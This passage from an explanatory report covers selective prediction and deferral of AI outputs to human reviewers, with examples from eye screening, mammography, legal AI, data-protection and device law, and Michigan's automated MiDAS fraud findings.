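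Kamath and colleagues trained their selector on labelled questions from a known outside source, hoping it would work better on questions from an unknown one. The main model had been trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The selector was trained on 1,600 such questions and 1,600 from another source, such as news articles. Half of the test questions came from a third source.

| Score used to select answers | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
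|---|---|
| Variance over 30 dropout runs | 24.5% |
| Highest probability | 48.2% |
| Selector trained on Wikipedia questions only | 53.7% |
| Selector trained with outside questions | 56.1% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The outside questions helped, but no more than averaging repeated runs did. Variance performed poorly, as it had with dropout in the glaucoma study. The main model was a BERT model from 2018, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Decision models now learn from many fields at once, which builds some of this variety into the main model. The approach could still help a law firm that has labelled cases from two states and is about to enter a third.

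### Changing how the model measures uncertainty

Sometimes the easiest repair is to compute a different confidence score from the same model. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Selective Prediction for Semantic Segmentation Using Post-Hoc Confidence Estimation*, studied trained networks that outline polyps, brain lesions or the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve that doctors measure to diagnose glaucoma. The usual score averages the network's confidence over all pixels. Suppose a network gives 100 of 10,000 pixels a 0.6 probability of being optic cup and gives each of the others a probability of 0.01. The average confidence is about 99 percent, even though the network is unsure about the optic cup, because nearly all the pixels are obvious background.

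Their alternative is

2 Σ pⱼŷⱼ / Σ (pⱼ + ŷⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability that pixel j belongs to the structure and ŷⱼ is 1 if the network marked it and 0 otherwise. For the same image it gives 0.46, which reflects the doubt about the marked pixels. On optic cup images from other collections, the selective risk averaged over all coverages was 0.27 with average confidence, 0.23 with random deferral and 0.15 with the new score. A perfect ranking would have given 0.12. The risk here is one minus the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one.

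Bayesian methods aim to make the model itself less certain about cases unlike its training data. Suppose nearly all the training patients were 60 years old. Many different relationships between age and risk would then fit the data equally well. Slavutsky and Blei's method, VIDS, did best in the simulation described earlier. When a 40-year-old arrives, it recalculates which versions of the model are plausible and becomes less certain if they disagree about that patient.

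To prepare for a new site, VIDS trains on many very small random samples of the training data. Most samples of 10 or 20 cases are unrepresentative in some way, and each imitates a different shift. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the new site, as long as the new cases fall within the range of the old ones. VIDS extends the idea behind Fisch and colleagues' selector because it works without knowing which hospital each case came from. It has not replaced the selector in medicine, since it was tested on photographs and small public tabular datasets, not hospital data. It also addresses only covariate shift.

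### Auditing released cases

After a rule goes live, a hospital can't rely on reviewers' corrections alone to monitor the model, because they contain no information about the outputs that nobody reviewed. Suppose reviewers at the hospital with confident errors correct 54 of their 180 deferred cases. That is 30 percent, the same rate as at the original clinic, where reviewers corrected 60 of 200, so nothing seems wrong. But 123 errors escape review at the hospital, compared with 40 at the clinic.

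The hospital therefore has to draw a random sample of released cases every month and have someone establish the correct answers. The sample size it needs depends on how large a rise in selective risk it wants to detect. The table assumes that selective risk is normally 2 percent and that the hospital wants to detect a rise to 5 percent. It uses a one-sided exact binomial test at the 5 percent level. The alarm threshold is the smallest number of errors that would be reached or exceeded in at most 5 percent of months if selective risk were still 2 percent. The last column gives the test's power, which is the probability that a month's sample triggers the alarm if selective risk has risen to 5 percent.

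| Released cases checked each month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of an alarm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 100 | 6 | 1.5% | 38% |
| 226 | 9 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 306 | 11 | 4.6% | 90% |

To reach the usual 80 percent power, the hospital has to check 226 released cases a month. If the error rate stays at 5 percent, the chance of at least one alarm within two months is 96 percent. If nothing changes, a false alarm will occur about once every two years.

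The original clinic released 800 images a month and reviewed 200, so auditing 226 of the released images each month would more than double its ophthalmologist's workload, to 426 images. That is still less than half of the 1,000 she would read without the model. A clinic that can't take on this much review could check about 75 cases a month and run the test every quarter. But a rise in the error rate from 2 to 5 percent adds 24 escaped errors a month, so a three-month delay in detecting it would add 72.

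A single sample for the whole hospital can also miss a local problem. If half the released images come from a new camera and only those have an error rate of 5 percent, the overall rate is 3.5 percent, and the chance of an alarm falls from 80 to about 40 percent. A new camera or newly amended statute should therefore have its own sample of 226 for its first months. If the alarm sounds, the site can send all of that camera's images or that statute's cases to reviewers and run the model silently on them until the site finds the cause.

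## What reviewers do with deferred cases

An audit of released cases measures how many errors escape review, but not how many the reviewer makes. Researchers who test deferral usually assume that she makes none, or that she decides a deferred case exactly as she would without AI.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

At the original eye clinic, the ophthalmologist reviews 200 images that include 60 of the model's 100 errors. The other 40 are in images she does not review. The table also includes the errors she makes herself.

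| Her error rate on deferred images | Her errors | Escaped errors | Total errors | Errors the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 5% | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

If the reviewer is wrong on 30 percent of the deferred images, she does no better on them than the model, and the clinic's 200 reviews don't reduce the number of errors.

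Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians diagnosed patients without AI. They were right on 80 percent of the diagnoses that a model mostly got right, but on only 66 percent of those it mostly got wrong.

The reviewer's error rate may also rise with her workload. In the next table, she is wrong on 5 percent of deferred images when she gets up to 200 a month. Above 200, she starts to rush and makes more errors.

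| Images reviewed | Escaped errors | Total errors if she stays at 5% | Her error rate when rushed | Total errors when rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 70 | 5% | 70 |
| 200 | 40 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 28 | 43 | 8% | 52 |
| 500 | 15 | 40 | 12% | 75 |

If her error rate never changed, every extra batch of reviews would help. When she rushes, 500 reviews leave more errors than 100.

These rates are invented, but people do become less accurate over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning, a difference of 11 more false alarms per 100 healthy women.

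### An experiment with 259 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption that clinicians ignore an AI system that withholds its output. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all in hospital medicine. Each assessed nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. For each patient, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing. A patient could have any combination of the three. The clinicians then chose treatments.

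Clinicians saw the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model gave a score for each condition. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, of which only about 10 percent were right. 125 clinicians were randomly assigned to see all the predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. Before starting, this second group had to correctly answer a question that checked they understood the message was not an opinion about the patient.

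The table covers only the 28 conditions where the model did badly.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Unneeded treatments, when it was absent | 38% | 53% | 40% |

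Wrong predictions led clinicians towards wrong diagnoses, an effect called automation bias. Withholding the predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost to its level without AI, but restored only about half of the lost treatment accuracy.

After the deferral message, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they did without AI, but missed diagnoses rose from 39 to 46 percent, a relative increase of 18 percent that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35 percent in relative terms, which was statistically significant. Withholding the bad predictions did not reduce missed diagnoses compared with showing them.

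Wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy most among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter than a physician's. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 51 percent, but recovered to 66 percent when the model deferred. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65 to 59 percent and recovered to 63 percent when the model deferred.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations for the missed diagnoses. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the test question. They may have focused on the conditions whose scores they could still see. They also rated the patients as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), and some research links slower, more deliberate reasoning to more diagnostic errors.

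The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Clinicians who saw the deferral message usually also saw scores for the patient's other conditions, and no group had predictions withheld without being told. Clinicians always reviewed the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected every comparison with those patients, including the one for missed treatments. Only the comparison between showing and withholding the predictions was randomized.

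It also tested reviewers with a nearly ideal rule, since the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose which predictions to withhold. A real rule also withholds many correct predictions, which help reviewers. Where the model was mostly right, seeing its predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Withholding a prediction therefore gains about 8 points when it is wrong (from 56 to 64) and loses about 5 when it is right. By this rough arithmetic, withholding improves accuracy only if more than 38 percent of the withheld predictions are wrong. In the 2017 retinopathy study, about a quarter of the withheld predictions were wrong.

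This calculation applies where a clinician decides every case and the model only advises. Where the output would otherwise stand without review, deferral can be worthwhile at much lower error rates. But the reviewer still learns that the output was uncertain, so the shift towards missed diagnoses could occur there too.

### Breast screening in simulation

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The company Vara built an AI system that clears mammograms it classifies as normal with high confidence and flags those it classifies as showing cancer with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest without any AI opinion.

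Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested this on past mammograms from two sites that had supplied no training data. The table compares a single radiologist with the AI system and with the two combined, counting only cancers that screening had found.

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
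| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI system was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the cases where it was confident, so the combination beat both. It correctly cleared 63 percent of all mammograms without a radiologist.

For the referred mammograms, the simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made years earlier, without AI. It therefore assumed that radiologists would make the same decisions when an AI referred the cases to them, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues later tested. The radiologists had also read these mammograms among many easy ones. If they had read only the hard ones, they might have been more careful, more tired or quicker to recall women.

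A Dutch simulation on more than 40,000 examinations has the same limitation. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) announcement *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the simulated hybrid strategy cut radiologists' workload by 38 percent without changing the number of recalls or cancers detected. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* adds that simple uncertainty scores worked at least as well as more demanding ones, though all the data came from one screening unit.

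### Breast screening in use

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed Vara's AI system in real use at 12 German sites. The study, PRAIM, included about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists. The software tagged 57 percent of mammograms "normal", but radiologists still read them all. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, prompting the radiologist to reconsider.

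Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. They chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, so this was not a randomised trial. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists and the software's prediction, but other differences between the groups may remain.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in which the AI was confident and disagreed with them, and they accepted 1,077, or 48 percent. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer, 12 percent of all the cancers detected in the AI group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. If any of those women had cancer, only the other radiologist or a later examination could reveal it.

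Radiologists also overruled the "normal" tag. They sent 8,032 women with that tag to the conference, which recalled 1,905 of them, of whom 20 had cancer, or about one in 95. If nobody had read the tagged mammograms, the estimated increase in cancer detection over screening without AI would have been 16.7 percent instead of 17.6 percent, and the reduction in recalls would have been 15 percent instead of 2.5 percent. These figures can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

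The tags may have changed how carefully radiologists looked. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms with the "normal" tag and 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert. Normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, and the study couldn't time radiologists who worked without AI, so the effect of the tag itself is unknown.

A smaller study supports the worry about false reassurance. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test with 60 mammograms, in 14 of which AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists working without AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity than radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion.

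At RSNA's meeting in late 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented a system that sorts each AI prediction into reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, and advises radiologists to use their own judgement on the uncertain ones. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that average sensitivity was 95 percent with the system, compared with 73 percent with ordinary AI and 62 percent without AI. (The article's summary gives 93 percent instead of 95.) The differences in specificity and AUC were not significant.

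These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66 percent of the negative readings were correct. In the German programme, where about 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, calling every mammogram normal would be correct 99.4 percent of the time. The test must therefore have contained an unusually large share of cancers, and radiologists may behave differently when cancer is rare. Bahl called for larger studies with more varied populations.

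### Law students and practising lawyers

Evidence on legal reviewers is much thinner. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about how they check AI answers. They found that 79 percent had come across at least one invented court case, and 53 percent checked AI answers only "sometimes". Although 82 percent knew that filing an invented case could be punished as contempt of court, 71 percent had no formal training in using AI ethically.

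Students who had come across invented cases several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach students to check. It is just as plausible that checking leads students to discover invented cases, since those who never check will rarely notice one. The survey relied on students' own accounts and did not test whether they could spot a wrong answer.

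The same paper shows why reviewers may never see the errors that matter. John and colleagues gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Suppose a firm accepts answers rated 9 or 10 and sends the rest to a lawyer.

| System | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the lawyer receives | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
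| Perplexity | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The prompt told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

John and colleagues leave the study of practising lawyers and judges to future research. Courts have punished lawyers for filing invented cases, so some lawyers don't check. But nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers catch before filing, so court records aren't enough to calculate an error rate. The legal studies described earlier mostly tested models, not the lawyers who would review deferred cases. A law firm therefore has to measure its own reviewers, for example by having a second lawyer recheck a sample of their decisions.

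### Choosing among reviewers

A site with several reviewers can prevent some errors by matching each case to a suitable reviewer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) does this with conformal prediction sets. When the set for a case contains several answers, the case goes to the reviewer who has been best at telling those answers apart.

Suppose the set for a photograph of a patient's skin contains "melanoma" and "harmless mole". Dr A is right in 90 percent of all skin cases but only 75 percent of those that require choosing between these two. Dr B is right in 80 percent of all skin cases but 95 percent of those. The case goes to Dr B, although Dr A has the better overall record.

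Each reviewer's score is her accuracy on past cases where both her answer and the correct answer were in the set. This can overstate the accuracy of a reviewer who often answers outside the set. Suppose a doctor reviewed 40 past cases of melanoma or harmless mole, named another condition in 20, and was right in 19 of the other 20. Her score is 95 percent, but she was right in fewer than half of the 40 cases.

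Bary and colleagues compared simulated reviewers on skin images with seven possible diagnoses, using 140 labelled decisions per reviewer. That is about 20 decisions per diagnosis if they are evenly spread, so small differences between reviewers may be due to chance. The method also needs a calibration set. A site without one could use the model's two most probable answers instead, but would lose the statistical guarantee.

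Hospitals also employ locums and new staff with no record in the system. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a deferral rule on many reviewers so that it can adapt to a new reviewer from a small sample of her past decisions. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. If the model has an 80 percent chance of being right and a typical doctor has an 85 percent chance, the case would normally go to the doctor. But if the doctor is a locum who has been right on only 70 percent of similar cases, the model's output should stand or the case should go to someone else. The method assumes that the new reviewer resembles those in the training data, and this assumption is less safe if she trained under another country's diagnostic criteria or law.

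### Reviewers who change during the day

A reviewer's record can also go out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues therefore adapt learning to defer to use the reviewer's current chance of being right. One version learns a separate rule for each point in a shift. Another also considers whether the reviewer was right on the last deferred case with a known answer.

Mou and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell during each day and partly recovered after breaks. The combined AUC of model and radiologist rose from 0.79 with an ordinary learned rule to 0.84. This pattern of accuracy came from a study of real trainee radiologists, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller.

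In a test based on people who had labelled everyday photographs, taking time into account raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the pattern over time, since removing the feedback on the reviewer's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. A clinic that knows its reviewers tire by late afternoon could therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable.

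When a reviewer is tired, the adaptive rule accepts more outputs without review, which is risky if the model is also doing badly, for instance after a change of camera. The clinic can instead hold non-urgent cases until the next morning. Mou and colleagues also warn that managers could use the records of reviewers' errors to monitor individual staff, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

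### What to show with a deferred case

A reviewer who receives a case with no explanation has to guess why the model deferred it. Seeing the model's preferred answer may mislead her, and a message that says only that the model deferred may make her think nothing is wrong. Naming the problem, such as a blurred photograph or a missing kidney test, is more useful because she can then do something about it. Explanations of why the model favoured an answer are less reliable. Jabbour and colleagues cite mixed results, including evidence that such explanations can lead people to trust a faulty model.

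When the reviewer sees the model's output also matters. In PRAIM, the radiologist recorded her own judgement before an alert appeared. A clinic can do the same with deferred images by showing the model's output only after the ophthalmologist has entered her diagnosis. If the two disagree, she can look again or ask a colleague.

When there are many possible answers, a shortlist, such as a conformal set, may help. Bary and colleagues cite experiments by Straitouri and colleagues in which people chose more accurately when they had to pick from a conformal set than when they could also answer outside it. But if the set omits the correct answer, a doctor who must choose from it will be wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a set containing both answers gives her no new information.

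The clinic can also put the deferred images and the monthly audit sample in one queue, without marking which are which. The ophthalmologist then can't treat deferral as a clue about the diagnosis, and her decisions on both groups are easier to compare.

### Where the law requires a person

An output with a low uncertainty score may still need human review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use health data face further limits.

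The refusal letter in the housing benefit example is a decision of this kind because no officer looked at the claimant's file, even though officers reviewed other claims. Unless a law authorises automated refusals, the agency needs an officer to decide every refusal. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are "not eligible" and the rule defers 60 of the others, officers have 360 files to read. The agency also needs a legal basis for automating approvals, since they have legal effects too.

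European data protection regulators' guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so an officer who only clicks "confirm" isn't enough. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output, so a deferral rule can be part of compliance. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July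 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, whether a medical device's output can be used without a doctor's review depends on the use that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a specialist reading them. Many other imaging products are authorised only as aids to a doctor who also reads the image. A hospital that accepted such a product's confident outputs without a doctor's reading would be using it outside its authorised purpose, however good the uncertainty score.

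Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that supports doctors' decisions isn't regulated as a device. To qualify, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for each recommendation and must not analyse medical images, among other conditions. In guiding principles published in 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts asked developers to consider how well the person and the AI perform together. Most of the deferral studies described here don't measure this.

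Lawyers are responsible for their work whatever tool they use. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises that how much checking an AI output needs depends on the tool and the task. A firm may therefore check only a sample when AI has done a rough sorting of documents. Sampling is not enough for court filings, because a lawyer who signs one in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed invented cases from ChatGPT and then stood by them. A lawyer can use a deferral rule to decide which citations to check first, but she still has to check the rest.

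### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let automated fraud findings take effect without adequate review. In October 2013, it introduced MiDAS, a rule-based program with no uncertainty score. The program looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sent claimants a questionnaire. If claimants didn't reply in time, it could find them guilty of fraud without any staff member reading the file. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The agency collected penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits from wages and tax refunds.

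The agency later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 false findings. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure how much they helped. But nearly half of the findings that involved staff were still wrong, so adding a person did not make the process safe.

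The program treated a missing reply as evidence of guilt. With a checklist of required facts, it would have marked the claimant's intention as unknown and sent the file to an officer, who could have phoned the claimant. That would have helped only if the agency had enough officers to make the calls and allowed them to drop the accusation. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whose property the agency had seized without due process could sue the state for damages.
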